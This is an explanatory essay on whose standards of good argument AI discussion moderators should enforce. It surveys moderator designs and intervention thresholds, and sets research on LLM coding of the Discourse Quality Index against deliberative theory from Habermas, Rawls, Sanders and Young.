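# Whose standards of good argument should AI discussion moderators enforce?

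## What an AI discussion moderator does and where a standard enters

An AI discussion moderator is software that helps run a conversation between people. It may decide who speaks next, prompt someone who has gone quiet, ask a speaker for a reason, flag an insult or sum up what the group has said. Most recent systems rely on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read a discussion as it unfolds and write messages into it. Organisers use these systems mainly because human moderation is hard to scale. As Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, human moderators can improve a discussion substantially, but their work takes time and money that large platforms struggle to find.

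*Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) found that computer scientists mostly use "moderation" for flagging and deleting unwanted posts, while social scientists use "facilitation" for the broader work of helping a group talk. AI systems now do both, and "moderator" can mean any person or system that intervenes in how a discussion runs. A mediator has the more specific job of writing statements on a group's behalf from what its members have said.

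Much of this work concerns deliberation, discussion in which people exchange and weigh considerations on a shared question before they form a view or decide. A common setting is the mini-public, a group of citizens that organisers select, usually by lot, to deliberate on a public question. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford University platform that runs such discussions online. Participants speak in small groups, with software in place of a human moderator. More than 30,000 people took part between 2018 and 2025.

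Many researchers define deliberation more narrowly. Behrendt and colleagues define it as a respectful and thoughtful exchange of arguments that aims at a collective judgment. Its dimensions are rationality, civility, equality and interactivity (whether people listen and respond to each other). Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere define it in *AI in Deliberative Democracy* as an exchange of reasons, arguments and justifications. Anyone who builds a moderator on one of these definitions has already decided much of what counts as a good contribution, which people disagree about.

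### One exchange, four responses

Suppose a town is debating whether to close a street to cars. Speaker A supports the closure and cites traffic counts from a trial. Speaker B says her mother can no longer reach the clinic, and adds, "you people never think of us." An AI moderator receives both remarks.

The moderator could ask B for evidence, such as how many patients the closure affects and whether there is another route. That request assumes that a claim deserves weight in proportion to the support others can check, which A has provided and B has not yet. The moderator could instead ask B to rephrase, because "you people" accuses a whole group of bad faith. This enforces a standard of respect, which applies whether or not B is right about the clinic. Or it could invite A to respond by explaining what the closure should mean for someone like B's mother, which treats B's remark, including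 its story and anger, as an already complete argument. Finally, it could say nothing, on the ground that each speaker has had a turn and a moderator should not judge how they used it.

B may hear the request for evidence as a sign that her mother's experience does not count, and the request to rephrase as a rebuke to the person who is losing out. A may think that the invitation to answer puts the moderator on B's side. If the moderator stays silent, A's supporters may conclude that nobody will stop an insult. The moderator does not question the traffic counts in any of the four responses, although a trial that ran only during the school holidays, for example, would prove little. A moderator that questions stories but not numbers is applying a standard, even if nobody wrote it down.

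### From light interventions to heavy ones

Moderators can do much more than these four things. One way to order the possibilities is by how much of the participants' own wording they keep.

Managing turn-taking is the lightest form of moderation. The Stanford platform queues speakers without intervening in what they say. It goes a little further when it privately prompts quiet participants, because these prompts can suggest arguments the group has discussed least. Even this mild feature involves a judgment about content, since somebody had to decide that neglected arguments should be heard.

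A summary adds no new argument, but it determines what the group thinks it said, and Behrendt and colleagues warn that automatic summaries can omit points of view. If the moderator in the street debate reports that "the trial data favour closure, though one resident raised access", the summary leaves out the clinic. A request for reasons places a demand on one speaker, while devil's advocacy places a demand on everyone, because the moderator argues against the view the group seems to be settling on.

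A moderator that suggests rewordings begins to write participants' messages for them. In one experiment that Behrendt and colleagues describe, people argued in pairs about gun control while an assistant built on GPT-3, an early LLM, offered them rephrased versions of their messages. A moderator can also remove messages. Human moderators tend to do this late, after what Korre and colleagues call an unofficial "escalation ladder" that runs from mild measures through threats to disciplinary action. A mediator that drafts a statement for the group to approve intervenes the most, because it replaces everyone's sentences with its own, while removal silences one person.

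A developer already chooses a standard by deciding which of these functions to build. Gelauff and colleagues used fewer interventions than their software allowed because they chose a neutral, observational style of moderation. When Östling and colleagues surveyed deliberation platforms, six of the twelve that replied used AI. Four of those six used it for automated reports, and none used it to check facts. A platform with no fact-checking function cannot apply the standard that moderators should correct false claims, however its prompts are worded.

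### Where the standard gets in

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, published their prompts in full, so their system is easy to examine. Groups of three chatted online about which of three candidates to hire as a professor, and each member held some facts that the others lacked. The moderator could post a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, or a devil's-advocate message. The software checked the chat every ten seconds. When it found a new message, one LLM (the evaluator) scored how helpful each intervention would be at that moment, from 0 to 100. If the top score exceeded 70, a second LLM (the generator) wrote that intervention. Otherwise the moderator stayed silent. If somebody posted while the models were working, the system discarded its own message and started again. The design raised the groups' accuracy, and it contains most of the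 points at which a standard can enter.

A standard enters most visibly through the prompt, the written instructions that the developer gives the model. Córdova and colleagues told the evaluator to raise the devil's-advocate score when members agreed rapidly and nobody had objected, and to lower it when views already differed, so quick agreement counts as suspect. They also told it to raise the nudge score when a participant had made only general remarks and named no specific attribute of a candidate, so contributing means supplying specific facts. That suits a task in which the correct candidate is by definition the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but it would suit the street debate less well. Other developers write other presumptions into their prompts. *When2Speak* (2026), a dataset on when a model should join a group conversation, includes a prompt with the instruction to stay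 silent if "the conversation is flowing well without you".

Developers can also have a model write the rules. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, started with hand-written prompts for three kinds of discussion, with 91 instructions in total. They then had an LLM draw up its own playbook from transcripts, participants' feedback and task outcomes, and revise it in rounds. In each round a judge model compared what the moderator would do under the new and old rules, and rules that consistently did harm were dropped. The final playbook had 53 rules, 23 of them with no source in the hand-written prompts. Much of the human standard moves into the judge's scoring guide, which the researchers had calibrated against 20 human annotators. The judge often favored silence, and in live groups the learned moderator took 24.7% fewer turns. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness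 in how the judge scored turns. It scored each one separately, so it rewarded restraint without weighing how a long silence affects a group. Calibration also can't settle which goal the judge should reward. Liu and colleagues observe that schools of mediation disagree about the goal: some want to empower the parties, some to change the story the parties tell about their dispute, and some to manage a process around their interests.

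Systems that learn from labelled examples learn a standard from the labels. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) found three definitions of when an intervention is needed in earlier work: when the discussion would otherwise derail, when a professional would have spoken, and only when observers agree that it is necessary. If a host says "Thank you, Joe" after an introduction, that counts as an intervention under the second definition, not under the first, and possibly under the third. A model therefore learns to intervene at different moments depending on which definition the labels follow. The standard also depends on who does the labelling. Korre and colleagues note that annotators split sharply over subjective qualities of discussion, largely because of their social backgrounds and personal biases.

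A standard also enters through the scoring scale. Researchers have built several scales for discussion quality, including the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which scores speeches on features such as justification and respect, and AQuA, which combines 20 features of a comment into one score. Anything a scale omits cannot prompt the moderator to intervene. If the evaluator of Córdova and colleagues read the exchange between A and B, all three scores would probably stay low, because the discussion has only just begun, both people have spoken, and they plainly disagree. The evaluator does not score rudeness or unanswered grievances, so the moderator would say nothing. Someone who believes in pure turn-taking would also choose silence, but here it would result from a gap in the scale.

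The threshold is how sure the system must be before it speaks. Córdova and colleagues used pilot conversations to help set theirs, looking for a level at which the moderator neither interrupted productive exchanges nor ignored a silent member. Their scoring guide put "moderate need" at 60 to 70 and "strong need" at 80 to 100, so with a cut-off of 70, moderate need is in practice not enough. Someone more worried about quiet members than about interruptions would have set it lower. A higher threshold does not necessarily improve the system's judgement either. When Tsirmpas and colleagues raised the threshold on a classifier that predicted professional interventions, it missed many more of them, while the share of its predictions that were correct hardly changed.

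Summaries and group statements also need a rule for combining views. Suppose forty residents comment on the street, and thirty of them mention traffic but only B mentions the clinic. A rule based on frequency drops the clinic. A rule that keeps every distinct objection preserves it, but gives one person's complaint as much room as a concern that thirty share. A search for common ground might drop both concerns. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that minority viewpoints are often underrepresented both in models' training text and in the summaries they produce, so a developer who specifies no rule is likely to get something close to the frequency rule. Córdova and colleagues could avoid the problem by telling the generator to list attributes without judging their importance, because every "exceptional" rating counted equally in their task, but towns have no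 such scoring key.

### When to speak at all

The threshold also raises the more general question of whether a moderator should lean towards speaking or staying silent. Tsirmpas and colleagues put this question to ten people and six open LLMs. They assembled a corpus from Wikipedia disputes, Reddit threads, public consultations, formal debates and radio discussions, and drew 1,224 excerpts of six comments each, 721 of which remained after participants flagged malformed ones. The people and models rated, on scales from 1 to 5, whether they would step in to encourage something constructive, step in to discourage something harmful, or leave the discussion alone.

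Most of the people chose not to intervene in a large majority of cases. The models chose to intervene far more often, usually to encourage. The gap was widest in 36 excerpts where no person agreed with the majority of the models. In those excerpts, people chose "no intervention" 61% of the time, compared with 6% for the models. The models chose encouragement 52% of the time. Many of these excerpts contained almost nothing to respond to, such as greetings, a "yes", or a host managing turns. Others were long personal narratives. Intervening too often was not the models' only problem. In one thread, a user aimed a crude description of pregnancy at an opponent. All ten people wanted to discourage it, but three of the six models proposed encouragement, perhaps because the users were still exchanging arguments.

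The 36 excerpts are the most extreme disagreements, so they exaggerate the typical gap. The ten people were language and communication graduates whom the researchers had trained in facilitation tactics, not working moderators. Their written guidelines also warned that too many interventions can annoy participants, while the models' main prompt did not. But the researchers tried five other wordings of the prompt on a fifth of the data, two of them with explicit cautions, and judged the models' answers broadly stable, so the missing warning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A more serious complication is that the models differed widely in a second experiment, where they had to predict whether a facilitator would speak next. One small model answered yes nearly every time, while another, Qwen 2.5 32B, identified between 2% and 26% of the real interventions, depending on the dataset.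 How often a model intervenes or predicts an intervention seems to depend on the model and on how the researcher puts the question.

It also depends on training. Two of the six models, both from Meta's Llama family, show the opposite fault in *When2Speak*. After training on that dataset, they and two other models broke in wrongly less than 1% of the time but missed 74 to 79% of the turns labeled as ones where they should speak. The tasks differ, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but a developer can evidently make a talkative model reticent by changing the training examples.

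The six models were small or already dated by 2026, and newer ones might time their contributions better. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 more recent models against the judgement of the conversations' participants. Groups of two to four chatted about research or planned a trip, then wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have contributed and marked when each should have appeared. When the models could see the whole transcript, they chose a moment that at least one participant considered ideal 57.8% of the time. When they had to decide live, turn by turn, that fell to 19.0%, and 46.4% of their placements came before any participant would have accepted the message. The models cited only the message's relevance in 92.8% of the reasons they gave for speaking, and they weighed waiting for a better moment in 0.14%.

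Outsiders who attempted the same live task were also early, in 39.7% of cases, so part of the problem is that nobody knows what a group will say next. The experiment also fixed the message in advance, so it tested when to speak more than whether to speak. Participants agreed unanimously on the ideal moment for only 30% of the messages, but for 77% there was at least one moment that everyone in the group found acceptable.

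## The view that moderators should ask for reasons and respect

Most research on AI in online discussion assumes that a good contribution gives reasons and that a good discussion is civil. Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, sorted 171 articles by the ideal each served and found that 115 dealt with rationality. Civility also received a lot of attention, while equality and reciprocity (whether people respond to each other) received much less. They collected the articles in mid-2022, before ChatGPT. Of the 115 articles on rationality, 66 were about making the structure of a debate clearer, for example by mapping its arguments, rather than questioning speakers. But the definitions of deliberation that developers use today still give high priority to reasons and respect.

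In the street debate, if A and B give no reasons, the town can only count votes, and B's mother loses because she is outnumbered. If A has to justify the closure to B, A has to address the clinic, however many people agree with A. Asking for reasons therefore protects people who would lose a vote. Respect matters because reasons only persuade people who are listening, and few people listen for long to someone who insults them.

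### Habermas on what a speaker owes

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) gave this standard its fullest defence. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he argued that anyone who makes a serious claim in effect promises to back it with reasons if a listener questions it, and that a listener who accepts the claim relies on that promise.

A listener can question whether a claim is true, whether it is right by norms that both people recognise, and whether the speaker means it. B's remark is open to all three questions. She claims that her mother can no longer reach the clinic, she accuses the other side of treating her neighbours unfairly when she says "You people never think of us", and she presents herself as meaning both. A could answer the factual claim by pointing to another route, and the accusation by showing that the planners consulted B's neighbours. No argument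 can prove sincerity, so listeners can only watch whether the speaker goes on to act accordingly. On this account, A and B both took on an obligation to give reasons when they spoke, and a moderator that asks B for reasons is holding her to it.

Habermas contrasted this kind of talk with strategic action, in which people use threats, rewards or deception to get their way. In real argument, the only pressure on anyone should be the force of the better argument. Habermas (1998), in *The Inclusion of the Other*, lists four things that people presuppose when they argue seriously:

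- Nobody shuts out a person who could make a relevant contribution.
- Everyone has an equal chance to contribute.
- Participants mean what they say.
- No outside pressure or inner compulsion decides whether they say yes or no, so only the reasons do.

He thought people already assume these conditions whenever they try to convince someone, even though real discussions always fall short of them. He did not write them as rules for a chairperson. For instance, it makes little sense to say that good arguments convinced a town if it locked the objectors out of the hall.

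These requirements serve a shared search for norms that deserve everyone's agreement. As Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) summarise the theory in *Measuring Political Deliberation*, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences, including the bad side effects. The mother's lost access to the clinic is such a side effect, so Habermas's ideal requires A to deal with it. The ideal also requires that participants be able to question the rules of the discussion. If B thinks the moderator's request for evidence is unfair, she should be able to say so and have the group settle the matter, which a fixed prompt does not allow.

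A moderator can help meet the first two presuppositions by inviting people to take part and sharing out speaking time. It can also stop open threats. But it has no good way to check sincerity, which causes problems later, when the theory becomes a measure.

### Rawls on reasons that others could accept

A reason can be sincere and well supported and still mean nothing to someone who starts from different beliefs. The American philosopher John Rawls took up this problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and how to live, yet they impose laws on one another. So when they decide constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, they owe each other reasons they sincerely believe other free and equal citizens could reasonably accept. Rawls called this public reason and considered it a moral duty that the law should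 not enforce.

Many religious citizens have objected. Suppose a third speaker, C, wants the street closed every Sunday because God commanded a day of rest. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff pointed out in 1997 that many believers hold, as part of their faith, that they ought to decide questions of justice on religious grounds. Requiring C to find other grounds means requiring C to set aside a conviction, whereas a secular neighbour can usually comply without changing anything.

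Rawls answered in "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997) with what he called the proviso, which lets citizens bring religious reasons into political discussion at any time, provided that public reasons for the same conclusion follow in due course. He had in mind movements such as the campaign against slavery, whose religious arguments supported conclusions that public reason also supports. C could therefore cite the commandment, as long as somebody eventually gave a public reason such as shop workers' need for a day off. This deals with the complaint that public reason silences believers, but it does less about the complaint of unequal burdens, because C's actual reason still doesn't count until someone offers a public one. Habermas later proposed a looser rule, under which citizens may argue in religious terms in public debate and only institutions such as parliaments and courts must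 restrict themselves to secular reasons.

Both rules are more permissive than a moderator that immediately asks C for a secular reason. Rawls deliberately left open when the public reasons had to appear and who had to supply them. He also exempted discussion in churches, universities and clubs, and a street closure isn't a constitutional question. His work therefore doesn't support telling a moderator to ask for "reasons others could accept" on every topic, though developers may have other good grounds for doing so.

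### From theory to index

Steenbergen and colleagues wanted to find out how close real debates come to Habermas's ideal. Their Discourse Quality Index scores only the parts of each speech that contain a demand, which is a proposal about what the group should or should not decide. The table gives the seven categories and the codes that A and B would probably receive.

| Category | Codes | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
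| Participation | 0: an interruption disturbs the speaker; 1: normal participation | 1 | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason with no link to the demand, or illustrations only; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of a group; 1: neutral; 2a: greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged | 1 | 0, perhaps also 2b |
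| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicit; 2: at least one positive statement | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Respect for others' demands | Same codes as for groups | Not coded | 0 |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignored; 1: mentioned but degraded; 2: mentioned neutrally; 3: valued | Not coded | 0 |
| Constructive politics | 0: speaker holds to a position; 1: compromise that belongs to another agenda; 2: compromise that fits this agenda | 0 | 0 |

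B never states a demand, but coders accept implicit ones, and hers is clearly that the street should stay open. Her justification score depends on how a coder reads the story about her mother. It gets a 1 if read as a mere illustration and a 2 if read as a complete inference (the closure keeps people from the clinic, so it is a bad idea). A's score is also uncertain, because the traffic counts get a 2 only if everyone can see why fewer cars would make the closure worthwhile. A gets no extra credit for having numbers. In the original study, the coders gave a 2 to a member of parliament who said, without offering any figures, that separate taxation gives women the courage to leave an abusive household.

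The two speakers differ more in their codes for respect, partly because of the order in which they spoke. A spoke first, before anyone had made an opposing demand or argument, so coders leave those two categories blank. B spoke second, attacked the people making A's demand and ignored the traffic counts, so coders give her a zero in both.

In their worked example, Steenbergen and colleagues calculated a total out of 6 by combining level of justification, respect for groups, and one point for any appeal to the common good. A gets 2 or 3. B gets anything from 1 to 4, depending on whether the coder accepts her inference, counts her mother among the least advantaged, and takes "you people" to mean the residents whom the closure would help. Two careful coders could therefore disagree about whether A or B had argued better. B could also easily raise her score by saying that frail residents in general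 can no longer get to the clinic, which would be a clear appeal to the common good. Critics reply that generalising in this way is a skill that favours the educated.

### How reliably language models apply it

Models need a human benchmark, but the original one is weaker than its overall agreement rate suggests. Two of the index's authors coded a 1998 British House of Commons debate on government priorities for women and agreed on 91.5% of 504 judgements. A third of those judgements were in categories where every speech received the same code, and on the rest they agreed about 87% of the time. Raw agreement was lowest on level of justification, at 73.2%. Cohen's kappa for that category was 0.615, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

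Bosley (2025), in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, tested models from OpenAI and Google and found that they applied the index about as reliably as human annotators. Showing the models speeches that experts had already coded improved their coding a great deal, up to about 25 to 50 examples. An earlier draft, Bosley (2024), used older models and about 1,000 coded speeches from the US Congress. The best models were off by about 0.43 points on average. Extra examples did not always help on the two justification categories, and one model got worse at judging the level of justification as it saw more. The draft also set a lenient standard for matching people, since it treated an average error of one point as the performance of a good human coder. On a scale from 0 to 2, someone could meet that standard by giving every speech a 1.

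Feiyang Liu's bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models* (2026), compared the pooled scores of four models with those of two trained coders, one of them Liu, on 200 excerpts from House of Commons debates about public safety. It covered three of the categories, with slightly adapted scales. The main statistic was AC1, which also corrects for chance agreement.

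| Category | Two humans (AC1) | Models and lead coder (AC1) | Two humans (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.05 |

Measured by AC1, the models agreed with a human coder nearly as well as a second human did. Liu had preregistered weighted kappa as the main measure, however, and on kappa the two humans barely agreed. Kappa is hard to trust here, because when most excerpts get the same code, chance alone would produce a lot of agreement, and kappa can be low even when coders mostly agree. But the coders also disagreed in substance. One gave the top mark for dealing with counterarguments to 47.5% of the excerpts, and the other gave it to 1%. When two people disagree this much, a model can easily agree with them as well as they agree with each other.

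More recent models still have this difficulty. In *From DQI to C-DQI*, Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, apply the index to 100 committee transcripts from the Israeli parliament. The models' agreement with each other averaged 0.40 on Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but was only 0.08 for level of justification. The index is meant for single speeches, and the models had to score passages of up to 1,500 words, often with many speakers, which may explain some of the disagreement. But when the models used a codebook that a model had written from academic work on deliberation, agreement was again low on justification, at 0.20, compared with 0.79 on "Respect and Civility".

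Human coders also agree less on rationality than on incivility. Stolwijk, Boukes and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use automated approaches to measure the quality of online political discussion?*, used 3,862 hand-coded comments on news videos. They drew their standards from Habermas, though they did not use the index itself. The coders' agreement (alpha) was 0.67 for incivility and 0.23 for rationality, according to the appendix, *Automatedly Measuring Deliberative Quality*.

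A moderator built on this standard will therefore probably enforce respect more consistently than reason-giving. Two models would usually flag the same insult, but they might well disagree about whether B had already justified her claim. Whether she is asked for evidence could depend on which model the organisers bought.

### A higher score without a better discussion

Even a perfectly reliable score on the index would not fully measure Habermas's ideal, in which people look together for an answer that all of them could accept. The index counts the justifications people state, but it has no category for whether a reason is true or whether anybody changed their mind.

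Suppose a moderator coaches A to score well. A tells B that her mother's access is an important point, but that the closure makes the street safer for children and the air cleaner, which is best for the town as a whole. This reply contains two complete justifications, an appeal to the common good, and a counterargument that A has explicitly valued. A's total rises to at least 5 out of 6, and A also gets the top code for respect towards counterarguments. B's mother still can't get to the clinic, and A has not said what she should do.

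In a real case of this kind from the original study, an opposition member raised a concern about the funding of pensions for men and women. The minister replied that the member "raises an important issue" and that the government's pensions review was in touch with actuaries about it. The coders gave this reply the highest mark for respect towards a counterargument, although the minister had not answered the concern.

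Part of the problem is that the index scores speeches separately, while theorists treat quality as a property of whole interactions, as Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues observe in *What is a Good Conversation?*. A coder who looks only at A's polished reply cannot tell that it fails to help B. The risk grows once developers use such scores to improve their products. The team behind the Stanford platform has already used a language model to rate contributions (*Estimating Contribution Quality in Online Deliberations Using a Large Language Model*, 2024). That is a sensible way to evaluate a feature, but a developer who then chose the moderator that produced the highest ratings might end up with one that teaches people to talk like the minister.

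Steenbergen and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They left sincerity out of their index because nobody can observe it, and they feared that guessing at speakers' motives would introduce large and possibly systematic errors. They treat Habermas's ideal as the far end of a continuum that real debates will probably never reach, so a score only indicates how far along that continuum a debate is. They advise coders to keep notes on what the categories miss. They also do not assume that better discourse leads to better decisions, and they built the index partly so that researchers could test whether it does.

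Defenders can also cite the political theorist Jon Elster, who wrote of the civilizing force of hypocrisy. People who only pretend to care about the common good still have to find arguments that fit the pretence, and they can't easily drop those arguments later. Once A has said in public that access to the clinic is important, A will find it awkward to oppose a shuttle bus.

These answers are good ones for a research tool. The index did not yet exist when the members of parliament spoke in 1998, so they were not trying to score well on it, and their scores were at least genuine evidence of how they argued. But a moderator acts on its scores while people are still talking, and they can learn what earns a good score. A continuum also doesn't settle when a moderator should step in. Bächtiger and Lindell note that research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality,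 so whoever sets the moderator's threshold has to choose one with little help from the theory.

Elster's argument holds up better, but it works only if somebody remembers what A said and brings it up again. An AI moderator could do that by asking A how B's mother should get to the clinic, checking whether the reply deals with the question, and then asking B whether it does. This would serve Habermas's ideal more directly than coaching A to add a second reason, though it might not raise A's score.

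## The view that stories, emotion and protest count as argument

B could raise her score on the Discourse Quality Index by talking about frail residents in general instead of her mother. The political scientist Lynn Sanders and the philosopher Iris Marion Young (1949–2006) objected to standards that reward this kind of rephrasing. They argued that calm, general speech comes most easily to people whom others already take seriously, so a group that insists on such speech will listen to those people even more.

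### Who gets believed

In *Against Deliberation*, Sanders (1997) admitted that opposing deliberation "seems irrational", since it only means settling conflicts by giving reasons. She worried about what happens when unequal people try it. She relied on studies of American juries, where everyone has one vote, hears the same evidence and has a duty to talk. Even there, women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less, and other jurors interrupted them more and almost never chose them as foreman.

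Sanders had two explanations. Some people are "more learned and practiced in making arguments", and listeners decide in advance whose word to trust, so a person can argue well and still go unheard. Coaching B to give reasons might help with the first problem but would do nothing about the second. It could even make things worse, because once a group agrees to count only proper arguments, its members have a respectable excuse for ignoring anyone who doesn't make one.

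Sanders preferred testimony, in which people share their own perspective with the group without having to show that anyone else shares it. This would bring the clinic into the discussion, but the town would still have to work out what to do about the street.

The juries met face to face. An online chat can hide a speaker's skin colour and accent, but it still shows spelling, vocabulary and dialect. Arthur Lupia and Anne Norton argued in 2017 that inequality persists in discussion even when the procedures are equal, so hiding faces is unlikely to remove it.

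### Greeting, rhetoric and narrative

Young called this problem internal exclusion. A person takes part in the discussion, but others give less weight to what she says because of unstated expectations about proper speech. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), Young described three kinds of communication that could help.

Greeting means openly acknowledging the people you want to persuade. A cites the traffic counts without addressing anyone, but could begin by telling B that the closure has clearly made her mother's life harder. This isn't evidence about the street, but it shows B that A is talking to her. A greeting can be as empty as the minister's praise for an "important issue", so a moderator that awarded points for greetings would repeat the index's mistake.

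Rhetoric covers tone, imagery, humour and anything else a speaker adapts to an audience. Chambers (2007), in *Public Reason that Speaks to People*, finds three arguments for rhetoric in Young's work. The first is that people often use a dispassionate tone to make self-interested claims look neutral. The second is that demands for a neutral style tend to exclude people who speak in a different idiom, most of whom have little power. The third is that a speaker who thinks about how to reach a particular audience has to consider what that audience needs. Chambers thinks the third argument influenced deliberative theory most. It gives everyone a reason to welcome rhetoric, because people in a discussion should speak to each other and not at each other.

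Narrative can bring out problems that nobody can yet state in general terms. Young's example was sexual harassment. Before the term existed, women who suffered it had no recognised complaint to make. By telling each other and then the public what had happened to them, they gradually identified a wrong that people could argue about and legislate against. If a moderator had asked them for a general claim at the start, they wouldn't have had one.

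Stories also correct what other people think they know. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, a chapter of the same book, Young opposed theorists who ask citizens to put aside their particular attachments and look only for what they have in common. She thought people in different social positions notice different things, and that a group needs all this knowledge to correct its biases. Someone who walks easily may never have noticed that the other route to the clinic has a steep hill and no bench.

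Young didn't want these forms to replace argument. She wrote that participants must still ask for each other's reasons and examine them critically. A group should listen to "all modes of expression that aim to co-operate" in solving a shared problem, and participants remain free to dispute each other's stories.

### When people refuse to argue

Protest is harder to count as argument, because protesters may not be trying to cooperate. In "Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy" (2001; published in Portuguese as *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, 2014), Young imagines an exchange between a deliberative democrat and an activist who refuses to join discussions in which powerful people have already fixed the agenda. The essay opens with rights that activists helped to win, including the eight-hour day and votes for women.

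Suppose the council asks residents how to close the street, without ever asking whether to close it. B's neighbours might post "Open our street" forty times and then leave the discussion together. None of these posts contains a reason, and a spam filter would delete most of them. But together they make it clear that the neighbours reject the question's assumption that the street should close.

Drake (2007), in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*, notes that Young concluded that democratic theory needs both deliberation and activism. Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before The Revolution*, looks for a rule connecting the two. He accepts that unequal power creates a tension between persuasion and more forceful methods, and would allow forceful methods only after honest attempts to persuade have failed. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends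 deliberation and raises challenges to activism in return. One difficulty is that people who treat every invitation to talk as a trap have no good way to discover that they are wrong.

A moderator could respond to the forty posts by keeping one visible, recording how many people sent it, and asking the organisers whether residents may discuss the closure itself. That would take the protest seriously without letting it bury everyone else's messages.

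### How deliberative theory changed

*Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010) named the older view, Habermas's model, Type I deliberation and the newer one Type II. Type II admits a much wider range of talk. The political theorist John Dryzek, one of its main advocates, would allow "argument, rhetoric, humour, emotion, testimony or storytelling, and gossip".

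Besides changing the rules about style, Type II theorists made room for self-interest. The index would probably mark B down for speaking up for her mother, but Jane Mansbridge and her co-authors argued that self-interest is information about the common good. If nobody mentions the mother's needs, the town may settle on a version of the common good that leaves her out. Other theorists relaxed the demand for sincerity. Dennis Thompson thought observers should judge people's arguments, not their motives. Mark Warren looked at effects, and counted an angry demonstration as a contribution to deliberation if it took one to make people notice unpleasant facts.

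The goal no longer had to be consensus, either. Dryzek and Niemeyer proposed that a group can succeed by reaching "metaconsensus", agreement about which values and beliefs deserve consideration. A and B could both accept that road safety and access to the clinic matter and still vote on opposite sides.

Habermas came to accept part of this view. In his later political theory, every form of communication can feed into deliberation, but people must then sort the claims by reasoning about them. Bächtiger and colleagues distinguish assessing the moral claims behind an angry protest from conducting that assessment through angry protest.

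The danger of Type II is that almost anything could count as deliberation. If every message that influences someone qualifies, a moderator has no basis for ever stepping in. Bächtiger and colleagues therefore suggest that a story belongs in deliberation if it does at least one of the following:

- It adds information, perspectives or implicit arguments that the group would otherwise miss.
- It gives a hearing to people who would otherwise be at an unjust disadvantage.
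- It builds trust, respect or other conditions that deliberation needs.

B's remark passes on the first count alone, since nobody else mentioned the clinic. They also suggest dividing a discussion into phases, with stories first and a systematic weighing of arguments afterwards. Bächtiger and Beste later developed a similar idea, that the right form of talk depends on the discussion's purpose.

Separate phases for stories and arguments would be easy to build into a moderator. But if the group tells stories on Monday and weighs arguments on Tuesday, B's story may be treated as a warm-up that nobody mentions on Tuesday. Someone would have to bring up the clinic then, and B may not be the person best placed to do it.

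### The charge of indifference

Carstens and Friess (2024), in *AI Within Online Discussions*, applied this criticism to software. Their argument starts from the review of 171 articles that Friess co-wrote, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Most research on AI for online discussion tries to promote rationality or civility.
2. Developers reduce both ideals to something that software can detect. Habermas's cooperative search for truth becomes argument mining, which looks for claims and premises in a text. Civility, which scholars define in several competing ways, becomes the absence of name-calling and vulgar words.
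3. These tools leave out a lot of legitimate speech. Argument mining often discards stories, questions and simple agreement as non-argument, while vulgarity filters catch expressions that some groups use without meaning any offence.
4. The people who lose out will mostly be those who are already disadvantaged, because education gives practice in formal argument. Some of them may censor themselves or stop taking part once they see which contributions the software favours.
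5. Developers who test only whether their software treats similar inputs alike will miss these effects. Choosing such a narrow test is a decision, and they could have made a different one.
6. Since the harm is predictable and continues a long history of ignoring the same groups, that decision expresses objectionable indifference towards them.

The phrase "objectionable indifference" comes from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who holds that the meaning of an action depends partly on its social background. Doing nothing when a familiar pattern of exclusion repeats can show that a person finds the pattern acceptable.

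Step 5 is why better training data would not be enough. A classifier that recognised formal arguments equally well in every dialect would still reject B's story, and it would reject a story from A too. The software would treat them identically, but if A has had years of practice at writing reports and B has not, the rule puts B at a greater disadvantage.

Developers might reply that they didn't create unequal schooling and shouldn't have to fix it. Carstens and Friess answer that developers already accept extra work to remove bias from training data, and that part of the harm comes from putting the tool into an unequal society. They want developers to identify the groups most at risk, involve them in the design, and abandon some tools. They accept narrow standards in some settings. A university faculty discussing new rules for PhD students, for example, can reasonably expect structured arguments,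 because everyone there is used to making them.

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Carstens and Friess support it mainly with the theories of Sanders and Young, and they don't measure who stops contributing when such a tool is in use. The size of the harm must also depend on the tool. Software that leaves B's story off a map of the arguments does some damage, but a moderator that publicly tells her she hasn't given a reason probably does more. And "indifference" describes a developer who never looked into the effects, not one who found that insults were driving people away and kept a strict filter for that reason, even if that choice was a mistake.

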